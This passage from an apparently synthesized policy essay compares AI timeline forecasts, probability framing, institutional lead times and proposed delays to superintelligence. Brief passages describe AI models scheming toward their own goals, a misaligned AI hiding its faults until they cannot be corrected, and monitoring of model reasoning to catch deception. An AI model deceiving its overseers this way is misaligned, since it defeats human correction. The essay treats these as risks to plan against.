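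METR's model instead uses the share of AI research and development that AI has automated. Because it doesn't separate research taste from engineering, it can help estimate when an AC or an SAR will arrive, but not how long it will take to get from there to superintelligence. In the same research note, METR found that changing one setting for how time horizons grow could move the AI Futures Project's AC date from 2028 to 2049. METR suspected that more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up work, would narrow that range.

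If every plan adopted the 95% test, Aguirre would have to leave out the forecasts for weaker systems, which would probably make his date later. Anthropic's forecast would become easier to check, and Brockman's claim that OpenAI had reached AGI would need evidence from a wide range of remote jobs. OpenAI's March 2028 target would need a separate test, such as the share of the company's research that AI can complete without human help. These changes would not settle how long takeoff lasts, so the converted dates in the table would still span about a decade.

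## Does it matter whether a plan uses one date or a range?

Even on a common scale, the plans' dates for superintelligence span about a decade. Whether a plan gives one date or a range affects how much of that uncertainty a reader sees.

| Form | Examples |
|---|---|
| A story with a year in it | AI 2027, Plan A |
| A window | *Situational Awareness* (AGI around 2027, superintelligence by 2030), *A Narrow Path* (3 to 15 years), Anthropic's 2025 web post (late 2026 or early 2027) |
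| "Could be as soon as" | Anthropic's 2025 submission to the White House, MIRI's 2024 briefing, OpenAI in 2023 |
| A full probability distribution | The AI Futures Project's forecasts |
| No date | The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, MIRI's draft treaty |

A story is easy to remember and can reach people who would never read a table of probabilities. The US vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to AI 2027 in an interview, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. But readers tend to treat the year a story names as a deadline. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord observes that most people think they can start complaining that nothing has happened once a named year arrives.

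A predicted year is even less useful without a definition of the predicted event. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could grade that prediction, since the report never defines AGI.

A range is more informative than a single date, but only if readers know how likely the date is to fall inside it. Miotti's group gave no probability for its range of 3 to 15 years. Amodei came closer to giving one in a February 2025 statement, quoted by Forethought, that a "country of geniuses" was possible by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The claim about 2030 is more useful because it could clearly turn out to be wrong.

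A forecast worded as "could be as soon as" is almost never wrong, because the phrase fits a 2% chance and a 60% chance equally well. A government should spend very different sums in those two cases. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord lists 14 common mistakes, including forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will" happen.

Officials can calculate with a distribution, but it is hard to summarize as a single date. Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution for the arrival of TED-AI peaked in 2028, yet he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. Ord divided the same forecast by presidential term and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. By this forecast, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

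A plan that gives no date can't miss a deadline, and it focuses readers on its conditions instead. But an official deciding whether a new agency would be ready in time must find a forecast elsewhere.

### Two forecasters with the same median

Suppose two forecasters both have a median of six years for superintelligence. One is fairly confident and the other is very unsure. Each uses a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The spread σ, the standard deviation of that curve, is 0.3 for the confident forecaster and 0.9 for the unsure one. The chance of arrival within *t* years is

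*P(T < t) = Φ(ln(t/6) / σ)*

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For four years, ln(4/6) is −0.405. Dividing by 0.3 gives −1.35, and dividing by 0.9 gives −0.45.

| | Confident (σ = 0.3) | Unsure (σ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of the probability | 4.1 to 8.8 years | 1.9 to 19 years |
| Arrival before a four-year institution is ready | 9% | 33% |
| Arrival after more than 15 years | 0.1% | 15% |

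If both forecasters simply say "six years", a government will respond to both in the same way, even though their forecasts call for different plans. The unsure forecaster has much more reason to want measures that work within months, because they see a 33% chance that the four-year institution will come too late, compared with 9% for the confident forecaster. The unsure forecaster also has more reason to start work that takes 15 years, such as founding a research field, which the confident forecaster would consider a waste of money. A wide range therefore strengthens the case for both fast and slow measures, and weakens the case for relying on the four-year institution alone.

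Revisions also matter proportionally less to the unsure forecaster. If both forecasters move their medians from six years to eight, the chance of arrival within four years falls from 9% to 1% for the confident forecaster and from 33% to 22% for the unsure one.

The drawback of a wide forecast is that it is hard to prove wrong. Fifteen years without superintelligence would almost refute a confident forecast of an earlier date, but not a wide forecast that gave this outcome a 15% chance.

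### Insurance against an early date

Many advocates of early action treat it like fire insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case for and against acting early. Language models drafted most of the report, and researchers checked and revised it. If transformative AI comes in the early 2030s and governments haven't prepared, the harm could be severe. If they prepare and it doesn't come until 2050, they will have paid early for testing facilities and technical staff that are useful anyway. Defense planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely one is.

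The argument depends on how likely the loss is as well as how large it is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a measure would prevent $50 billion of damage if superintelligence arrived within four years. The measure is worth $4.5 billion on average to the confident forecaster and $16.5 billion to the unsure one. Both should pay for it if it costs $2 billion, but only the unsure one should if it costs $10 billion. A commenter on the forum post *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 0.01%. At that probability the measure is worth less than $5 million, so the argument fails for someone that sure.

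The first problem is false alarms. If officials act on a 9% chance that superintelligence will arrive in a given period, 91% of the time it won't. Voters may well then think the warning was a mistake, even though people don't usually regret buying fire insurance when their house doesn't burn down.

Unlike insurance, which has a known price, some precautions do harm that is hard to measure. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature regulation can favor large companies over startups and discourage research, and that nobody can count the innovations lost as a result. If rules let a few companies dominate the industry, repealing those rules later won't bring back the competitors. The argument for precaution also needs a separate limit, because a large enough imagined catastrophe can justify almost any spending. A reasonable limit is to require much stronger evidence for steps that governments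 can't reverse.

Advocates can also lose credibility. The LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* raises the concern that AI 2027 was "crying wolf" and exhausting people. One of the scenario's authors replied that the timeline had been an honest belief. That answers the charge of exaggeration, but people may stop listening after an honest forecast too. Forethought's essay predicts some loss of credibility in 2027, and suggests that if transformative AI takes until 2035, the people who warned about it may have lost much of their influence by the time it matters most.

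Hedging can also reduce trust. One reader told the AI Futures Project that its change of date had made them "lose some trust" in the group's forecasting. The same reader objected to the group's doubts about its own intuitions, and asked why anyone else should have confidence in them.

### Triggers and portfolios

A government can decide in advance what evidence would make it act, instead of relying on a date. Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials reconsider any plan based on a late arrival once AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or once AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. They think security measures should respond to what AI can do in a laboratory, while help for displaced workers can respond to changes in jobs and wages.

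They also caution against automatic trip wires. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, and policy hardly changed. People also argue about whether AI has reached a threshold. Redwood Research estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on software that is easy to check than on METR's tasks. A 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then mean six working weeks on easily checked software, so officials could already disagree about whether AI has met the condition on software projects.

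A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time for the response to work. Suppose a government waits until AI has automated half of AI research before it starts building an inspectorate, which takes four years. If superintelligence arrives two years after the trigger, the inspectorate opens two years after superintelligence. Governments therefore have to start work on slow measures before the trigger, and can then use the trigger to decide when to apply them. MIRI's off switch would work this way if governments built it now and agreed on when to use it.

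A portfolio spreads effort over several possible dates. Ord wants someone to be working on each plausible period, though individuals can specialize. He thinks governments do too little about an early arrival, while people who already work on AI safety may be doing too little about a late one. When he wrote the essay, he put the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect would keep about 80% of its expected value. In the *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* interview, he allows for a loss of up to half, which is still worth accepting if the slow project would otherwise do ten times as much good.

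The share given to each date should depend on both how likely the date is and how much the work can achieve. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that if people keep control of AI, the future is worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because extreme concentration of power is less likely. If the two dates were equally likely, someone trying to prevent an AI takeover should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that case as in the 2035 case. Experienced researchers who can start immediately may meet that condition, but funders often won't, because it takes years to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars.

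Some measures can't be combined. A government can pay for inspectors, alignment research and a retraining program at once, but it can't join MIRI's halt while racing to superintelligence as Aschenbrenner wanted. A wide range of dates doesn't help much with that choice, and governments have to decide which danger is worse.

### How the press read the 2026 revision

When the AI Futures Project published its new model in December 2025, several newspapers reported that the group had given up on its prediction. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described a leading "doomsayer" rethinking the date of humanity's end. Inc.'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) claimed that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI kills everyone in only one of the two endings, and this happens in 2030.

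The AI Futures Project published its clarification in late January and identified three mistakes:

- **Certainty:** some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.
- **Mode against median:** some compared 2027, the old most likely year, with the new model's result at median settings.
- **The wrong forecaster:** some presented the default result on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's settings.

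According to the group, the Guardian and the Daily Mirror made all three. The Guardian story, which the Irish Examiner also ran, mentioned that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had expected a later date. But it gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, which made the delay look like about seven years, when Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half.

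The group was partly responsible, because it had put 2027 in the title and, as it admitted, hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. The launch post on Astral Codex Ten had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but far more people saw the title. Even Sarma and colleagues, who cite the clarification, describe Kokotajlo as moving from about 2027 to about 2030, though his median was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

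A revision would refute a forecast only if the forecast had ruled out the new evidence, and the authors had always given later years a large probability. This revision was also small compared with Kokotajlo's earlier ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that his median was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, and 2027 at the end of 2022. In April, about two months after the clarification, the group moved its dates earlier again.

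### What outside forecasters expect

Surveys of AI researchers have produced much later dates than most of the plans, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In its 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked some participants about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the combined forecast, the chance of this was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. For "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, the 50% date was 2116.

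That 69-year gap is hard to defend, because an AI that can do every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues partly attribute it to full automation also requiring companies to adopt the machines, but the survey's questions covered only whether the machines could be built. Participants probably found it easier to imagine automating a list of tasks than whole occupations. AI has changed so much since 2023 that the survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its dates were already earlier than those in the 2022 survey, by 13 years for high-level machine intelligence and 48 years for full automation.

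| Who | When | AI in question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2022 | Does every task better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Does every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Could replace people in any occupation | 2116 |
| Participants in an AI forecasting survey | 2025 | Better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Panel of experts and superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050 |
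| Users of a forecasting site | July 2026 | First "general AI" under the site's rules | November 2030 |
| Toby Ord | July 2026 | Could take over the world and doubles scientific progress | 2038 |

The 2025 figure is from AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Lee reports a panel date 20 years later than the Metaculus crowd's, although the two forecasts were made only months apart. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since Metaculus needs a test it can check, which is usually an easier one. The range Metaculus displays, from March 2028 to October 2036, ends long before the panel's median. Averaging the two medians would give 2040 and hide the disagreement. Ord's own 80% range runs from about three years to more than a hundred, which is wide enough to include both.

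Recent results favor the earlier forecasts. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, so the jump was less dramatic than it looked. In another 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts gave AI no more than a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, 14 years before that date.

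Participants in the 2025 forecasting survey were about right on benchmarks, which is a point in favor of their 2030 median. But Epoch AI describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community, so they aren't a neutral sample.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. Applying the same ratio to Anthropic's March 2025 forecast would put powerful AI between early 2027 and autumn 2030. This pattern comes from much shorter forecasts, though, and may not hold for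 one covering nearly two years.

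## How do short timelines favor emergency measures?

A measure helps only if it starts working before the danger arrives. A government that expects superintelligence in two years gains nothing from an inspectorate that opens in four. Short timelines therefore rule out slow measures, whatever their merits, and leave those that presidents, chief executives and existing agencies can carry out within months.

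But ruling out a slow measure requires a very confident forecast. Suppose, with invented figures, that an inspectorate would cut the risk of catastrophe by 40% and take four years to set up, while voluntary audits would cut it by 5% and take three months. If superintelligence is certain to arrive in two years, only the audits would help. Otherwise, a government that can adopt only one should choose the inspectorate if it has a better than one-in-eight chance of opening in time, because it would cut the risk by eight times as much. Ruling it out therefore requires being at least 87.5% sure that superintelligence will arrive within four years.

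### How long institutions take

| Measure | Proposed | In effect | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | March 1970 | Over 11 years |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 (due) | 6 years 7 months |
| US framework for early access to frontier models | June 2, 2026 | August 1, 2026 (deadline) | 60 days |
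| Outside auditors under the White House accord | September 29, 2026 | December 31, 2026 (deadline) | 3 months |

The IAEA was founded three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it, which is quick for an international body, but at first it had no general right to inspect all of a country's nuclear material. Its board approved a standard agreement for such inspections only in 1971, more than 17 years after the proposal. OpenAI and Miotti both want an inspectorate modeled on the IAEA, mainly for its inspections, so 17 years may be a better guide to how long that would take than three and a half.

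The Non-Proliferation Treaty's lead time depends on when one starts counting. Ireland first raised the idea at the United Nations in 1958, but the United States didn't submit a draft until 1965. The treaty entered into force about four and a half years after that draft.

Executive action is much faster. The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the government's cyber defenses and 60 days to design the framework. The framework lets developers give officials access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

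The accord that six AI companies signed with the White House in September at first set no dates. By mid-October, the government's AI task force had adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On December 3, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

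These measures are fast partly because they require little. The June order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing, and the accord creates no legal duties. Much of the time spent on the Non-Proliferation Treaty went to persuading reluctant countries to bind themselves, which neither American measure involves.

### What is possible with two, five or ten years left

The lead times below come from the plans where they give one, and otherwise are estimates from precedents like those above.

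| Recommendation | Lead time | Two years left | Five years left | Ten years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary evaluators and slowdowns (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Weeks to months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Export controls and government testing (Anthropic in 2025) | Months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inspectors in the largest American and Chinese data centers (Bourgon) | Months, once both leaders agree | Yes | Yes | Yes |
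| Compute cap that starts with a government request (Aguirre) | About a year, including chip security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Federal law on testing and pacing (Amodei) | Several years | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Data centers that can resist a determined state (Aschenbrenner) | Many years | No | Doubtful | Probably |
| Inspectorate modeled on the IAEA (OpenAI, Miotti) | Four years to found, longer for full powers | No | Barely | Yes |
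| Chips that inspectors can monitor remotely (MIRI) | Three to seven years | No | Possibly | Yes |
| A science of controllable AI (Miotti) | About 20 years | No | No | No |

With two years left, nearly every measure that is still feasible depends on a company's consent or a national leader's order. Five years would be enough for a federal law, and perhaps for an inspectorate if work started almost at once. With ten years, governments would have time for everything except Miotti's research program, which would be half finished.

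A halt is possible in all three cases if the American and Chinese leaders want one, but with two years left it would lack many of the safeguards in MIRI's draft treaty.

For a measure already under way, only the time remaining matters. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems are now only a year away because the European Commission proposed them in 2021, when few governments expected superintelligence soon. The remaining time can also grow, as it did when an amendment postponed most of these duties by 16 months from August 2026.

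### Who acts, and under what rules

A short timeline gives more power to the few people who can act within weeks. In May 2026, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the White House was considering a working group of technology executives and officials to design its oversight of AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that President Trump, on signing the September accord with company leaders, said AI firms should police themselves. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the companies can still decide how much oversight they get.

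A Forethought researcher estimated the chance of a coup in the United States if the country gains a decisive lead in AI. The estimate was 22% if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 10% if that happens by 2035, and 7% if it happens by 2045. These are rough guesses, and emergency politics would account for only part of the difference between them. Much of the difference comes from an expectation that takeoff will be faster if it starts sooner.

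Short timelines also make governments rely on existing organizations. The June order created no new agency and gave the work to the Treasury, the Departments of War and Homeland Security, and the National Security Agency (NSA), whose director decides which models the framework covers. These bodies know a lot about cyberattacks, and the order's classified tests measure only a model's cyber abilities. A new agency might have focused first on the risk of losing control of AI, but it probably wouldn't have been running by August.

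The same applies outside government. In the 2027 case, Forethought expects one of today's leading companies to build the first transformative AI. People who already work with those companies can therefore achieve more, while recruiting students or supporting candidates for state office would take too long to help.

Rules written in a hurry are also rougher. The accord is two pages long. The companies' auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may start work with no agreed standards to audit against. Stan notes that they also have no deadline for finishing. The framework from the June order is confidential, and in September advocacy groups asked the president to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

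When timelines are short, it can be reasonable to accept a crude measure that can be introduced quickly. Aguirre's and MIRI's compute caps are crude because the amount of computation is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. But inspectors can estimate computation by counting chips, while a good test of a model's intentions may take many years to develop.

### The case for acting fast

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He accepts that governments often move slowly for good reason, because they have grave powers. But in June he thought that even the new measures were at least a year behind AI. Anthropic had earlier recommended policies that kept options open and made a fast reaction possible later, partly to prepare for this.

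Legislatures can deliberate for a long time and then act quickly. The Patriot Act, which widened American surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. How long a law takes to pass therefore depends partly on how worried legislators are. That gives some hope for federal AI law even with two years left before superintelligence, but a law passed as quickly as the Patriot Act would also be an emergency measure.

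Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, took the argument furthest. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), he imagined a company that is sure it will build AGI by 2027 and will follow any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months. He wanted a plan ready for that company, and thought anyone who gave such timelines more than about a 10% chance should want one too.

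Hobbhahn assumed no breakthroughs in alignment, no major treaties and no major new laws in the United States or Britain. Under those conditions he set two minimum goals. The first is that by the time AI can replace a top researcher, companies can protect their models from the hackers of leading states. The second is that when an AI first greatly speeds up safety research, its developers can detect any attempt it makes to scheme (secretly work toward its own goals) or stop the attempt from succeeding.

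To reach the second goal, Hobbhahn wanted companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable, even if that doubled the cost of ordinary use. They would monitor that reasoning in detail and build controls that work even if the model is trying to deceive them. He compared the plan to adding brakes to a car before anyone thinks about airbags, and thought it was far from sufficient.

His political assumptions have held up well. Almost two years later, Congress has passed no major law on frontier AI, and outside audits are still voluntary. Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks is about half of what his hypothetical company would accept. But planning around such assumptions can help make them true, because if everyone who worries about AI plans for a world without treaties, no treaty will be ready when governments want one.

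### What emergency measures leave behind

Emergency powers often outlast the emergency. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government used to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress kept renewing it, narrowed it in 2015 and let it lapse in 2020. President Carter declared a national emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in 1979. The hostages came home in 1981, but presidents were still renewing the emergency more than four decades later.

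Section 215 needed a vote in Congress to continue, and it eventually ended, while a president can renew a national emergency alone. If an AI agency gets the power to block models quickly, that power should therefore lapse unless the legislature votes to keep it.

Institutions built quickly can be hard to repair. President Bush proposed a Department of Homeland Security in June 2002, and by March 2003 it had absorbed most of 22 agencies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, put the merger on its high-risk list that year, and the department's financial management was still on the list two decades later. An AI regulator built in nine months could have the same trouble, and AI would change far more in two decades than airport security did.

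Forecasters also lose credibility when a predicted date passes and nothing happens, and so do officials who acted on the prediction. If a minister pulls staff from other work to prepare for 2027 and nothing happens, it will be harder to get them back in 2029. The public can also stop paying attention to declared emergencies. The United States has dozens of national emergencies in force, and most citizens would struggle to name more than one or two.

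These harms are much less serious than human extinction, so they can't outweigh the argument for emergency measures for someone who is confident that superintelligence will arrive soon and that the risk is high. They matter more to someone who thinks superintelligence will probably take 15 years, because that person expects to live with the emergency measures for most of that time.

### Does a longer timeline offer more leverage?

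Forethought uses "leverage" for how much good someone's work would do if a given timeline turned out to be right. It finds that work to prevent an AI takeover has the most leverage on timelines of two to ten years, while work to improve the future if there is no takeover, for example by preventing coups, has the most leverage on timelines of more than ten years.

The second result follows because better institutions are worth little if AI takes over anyway, so their expected value scales with the chance of avoiding a takeover. If that chance were, hypothetically, 60% on a short timeline and 80% on a long one, the same improvement would be worth a third more on the long timeline.

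Longer timelines also give the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, more time to grow. Forethought reports that the community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates, from 2027 to 2035, would multiply its resources two to six times. But governments and other funders would probably also spend more by then, leaving the community fewer good opportunities. It might also have less influence over whichever company or country was in the lead.

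Even so, the estimates don't favor the latest date. One of the two researchers valued a future without a takeover about a third less in the 2045 case than in the 2027 case, and the other valued them about equally. This was mainly because they expected China to have more influence by 2045, which they thought would make extreme concentration of power more likely. They admitted they might have ranked the cases differently on another day, so their figures are too uncertain to base a budget on, but they do show that urgency alone doesn't make an early date the best one to prepare for.

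A common reply is that capacity built early is useful whether timelines are short or long. One reader of Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer well to longer ones and do little harm, and thinks work aimed at long timelines transfers less well. Forethought partly agrees, since researchers who prepare for 2027 can work on other problems if AI takes longer. But it adds that some work that takes a long time has to start now, such as helping to build a field of AI safety research in China.

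The reply is convincing for skills and equipment, but much less so for authority. People who learn to test models in 2027 will still know how in 2040, and a register of AI chips will still be useful if someone keeps it up to date. But a president's power to stop a company's training run without court approval doesn't become more valuable with age, and a later president may use it for something else. Governments that are unsure when superintelligence will arrive can therefore build capacity freely, but should be more careful about granting powers.

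### Do short timelines raise support for action?

There is little direct evidence that short timelines favor emergency measures, though many advocates assume they do. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* argues that if people expect AGI within five years, policymakers should expect more support for AI laws, but the best test so far found no such effect.

Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts made people more worried about unemployment. An earlier date generally didn't make them more worried than a later one, and it didn't raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About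 Losing Jobs to AI*, the two researchers concluded that Americans' beliefs about the risks of automation are "stubborn".

The experiment was about jobs, and people might react differently to a forecast of AI that escapes human control. It took place in March 2024, before AI could do most of what now alarms governments. Reading one short text is a weak treatment, and with about 600 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that moving a date from 2040 to 2028 will by itself win votes.

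Surveys of officials can't settle whether short timelines increase support for emergency measures, because they don't vary the expected date of AGI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that Republican officials' support for regulation rose between 2022 and 2023, when local officials were asked the same questions. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys may have made AGI seem closer, but it also let officials try the technology for themselves.

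In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security specialists, most with experience in the US government. Of these, 63% expected AGI-like systems by 2032, and the group expected superintelligence roughly five years after AGI. Respondents broadly wanted guardrails but had little confidence that institutions could deliver them, and 59% named speed of response among the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats. The researchers recruited through professional networks, so the sample probably overrepresents people who worry about AI.

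The public doesn't seem to need a forecast to feel urgency. In a Fox News poll, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. The change in White House policy in 2026 didn't follow a new forecast either. Axios attributes it to the hacking skills of models like Claude Mythos Preview. After spending its first year removing safety rules, the administration signed the June order within two months of seeing what Mythos could do.

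Politicians who are persuaded that timelines are short may still not want to slow down. *What Washington Says About AGI* used AI models to search for and score the public statements of every member of Congress. The method is noisy, but it found about 20 members who took AGI seriously. Around a third of them were mainly or only worried that China would build it first.

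## How much time would the proposed delays buy?

A government that needs four years to build an inspectorate can also try to delay superintelligence until the inspectorate is ready. The proposed delays would give it anywhere from a few days to several decades more.

### Ten years under Plan A

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Neither country has to trust the other, because they jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all to data centers that both can inspect. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports that the authors expect inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips and that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing their interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial cost of that equipment at less than $10 billion.

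The deal slows AI mainly by slowing the improvement of algorithms, while computing power keeps growing. Companies have to publish their research, so they gain less from their discoveries because competitors can copy them. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, Romeo Dean, a member of the group, heard the objection on a podcast that researchers want to publish, so openness may encourage their work more than secrecy would. Dean found the objection compelling and said that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

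From the early 2030s, the two governments raise the permitted level of AI capability together. In the mid-2030s they stop at TED-AI, which matches top human experts, and spend about five years using these AIs to solve alignment. The AIs work in sealed data centers under constant monitoring, so people can get useful research from them before fully trusting them. Kokotajlo thinks ten years of purely human research probably wouldn't be enough, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, thinking at 100 times human speed, could finish in a few years. He expects a delay of a few months to be too short, because a clever misaligned AI could hide its faults until it was too late to correct them, and because developers might have to redo training several times.

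Alexander gives several reasons for not taking much longer than a decade. International agreements tend to break down. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips could use them to build a decisive military AI in somewhat more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let people train dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, which inspectors couldn't reliably find.

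Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites Plan A's own estimate of a 48% chance that the deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, that chance would reach 73% after 20 years and 80% after 25. The growing risk is a good argument against planning for a much longer delay, but the 48% estimate also means that Plan A has only about an even chance of getting the ten years it needs.

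Governments may never agree to Plan A. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. Friedman's main objection is that China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A reader of the project's launch post thought a president frightened enough to sign the deal would take over the AI companies instead of leaving them in private hands.

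### Longer stops and a limit on chips

| Plan | What governments restrict | Time it is meant to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Algorithmic research and AI capability | About 10 years |
| Plan A with limits on chips | The supply of computing power | 15 to 30 years |
| Plan S | All frontier AI development | More than 25 years |
| Plan B | American development, without a deal | As long as the lead over China allows |

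Plan S is a halt like the one in MIRI's draft treaty. The AI Futures Project calls it a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. The choice between them depends partly on what people would do with the extra decades. One reader wanted to use them to raise human intelligence, but Kokotajlo replied that raising it substantially across the whole population would take at least 40 years. Another reader expected the world to become more peaceful over a century, as Europe has since 1926, and thought a friendlier world would handle AI better.

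A secret project with 100,000 chips would be more dangerous under Plan S than under Plan A. Under Plan A it would have to compete with much larger public projects, but under Plan S no one else would be making progress. The AI Futures Project imagines such a project in 2040 that has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and is only a few years from automating AI research. The reader who raised the idea of a century-long pause thought spies would probably discover the project, and pointed out that AI chips seem to wear out after about five years.

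The proposal to limit chips leaves algorithmic research mostly unrestricted. Its supporters argue that inspectors can count chips and factories, whereas limiting research would require regulators to judge which research makes AI more capable. One supporter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also describes the chip supply as a source of leverage, because AI relies on so much computing power from one specific supply chain. A sudden improvement in algorithms would be less dangerous under the chip proposal than under Plan A, since the world would have fewer chips to run them on.

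*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers some support for the idea that limiting chips would buy time. In its model, researchers need computing power for experiments, so slower growth in computing power also slows algorithmic progress. If computing power grows half as fast, the length of tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. A doubling that takes four months would take eight, so ten doublings would take 80 months instead of 40. But the model's assumptions rule out an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone, the case where limiting chips would help least.

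Governments could go further and destroy chip factories and their equipment. A reader who proposed this estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train cutting-edge AI again, leaving time to negotiate a new agreement if the old one failed. The AI Futures Project thought this might be as good as Plan A, but again worried about secret projects.

### Days or months from Anthropic's measures

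Without a treaty, the delays are much shorter. On December 1, Lifland estimated the effects of the measures that Anthropic has adopted or proposed:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

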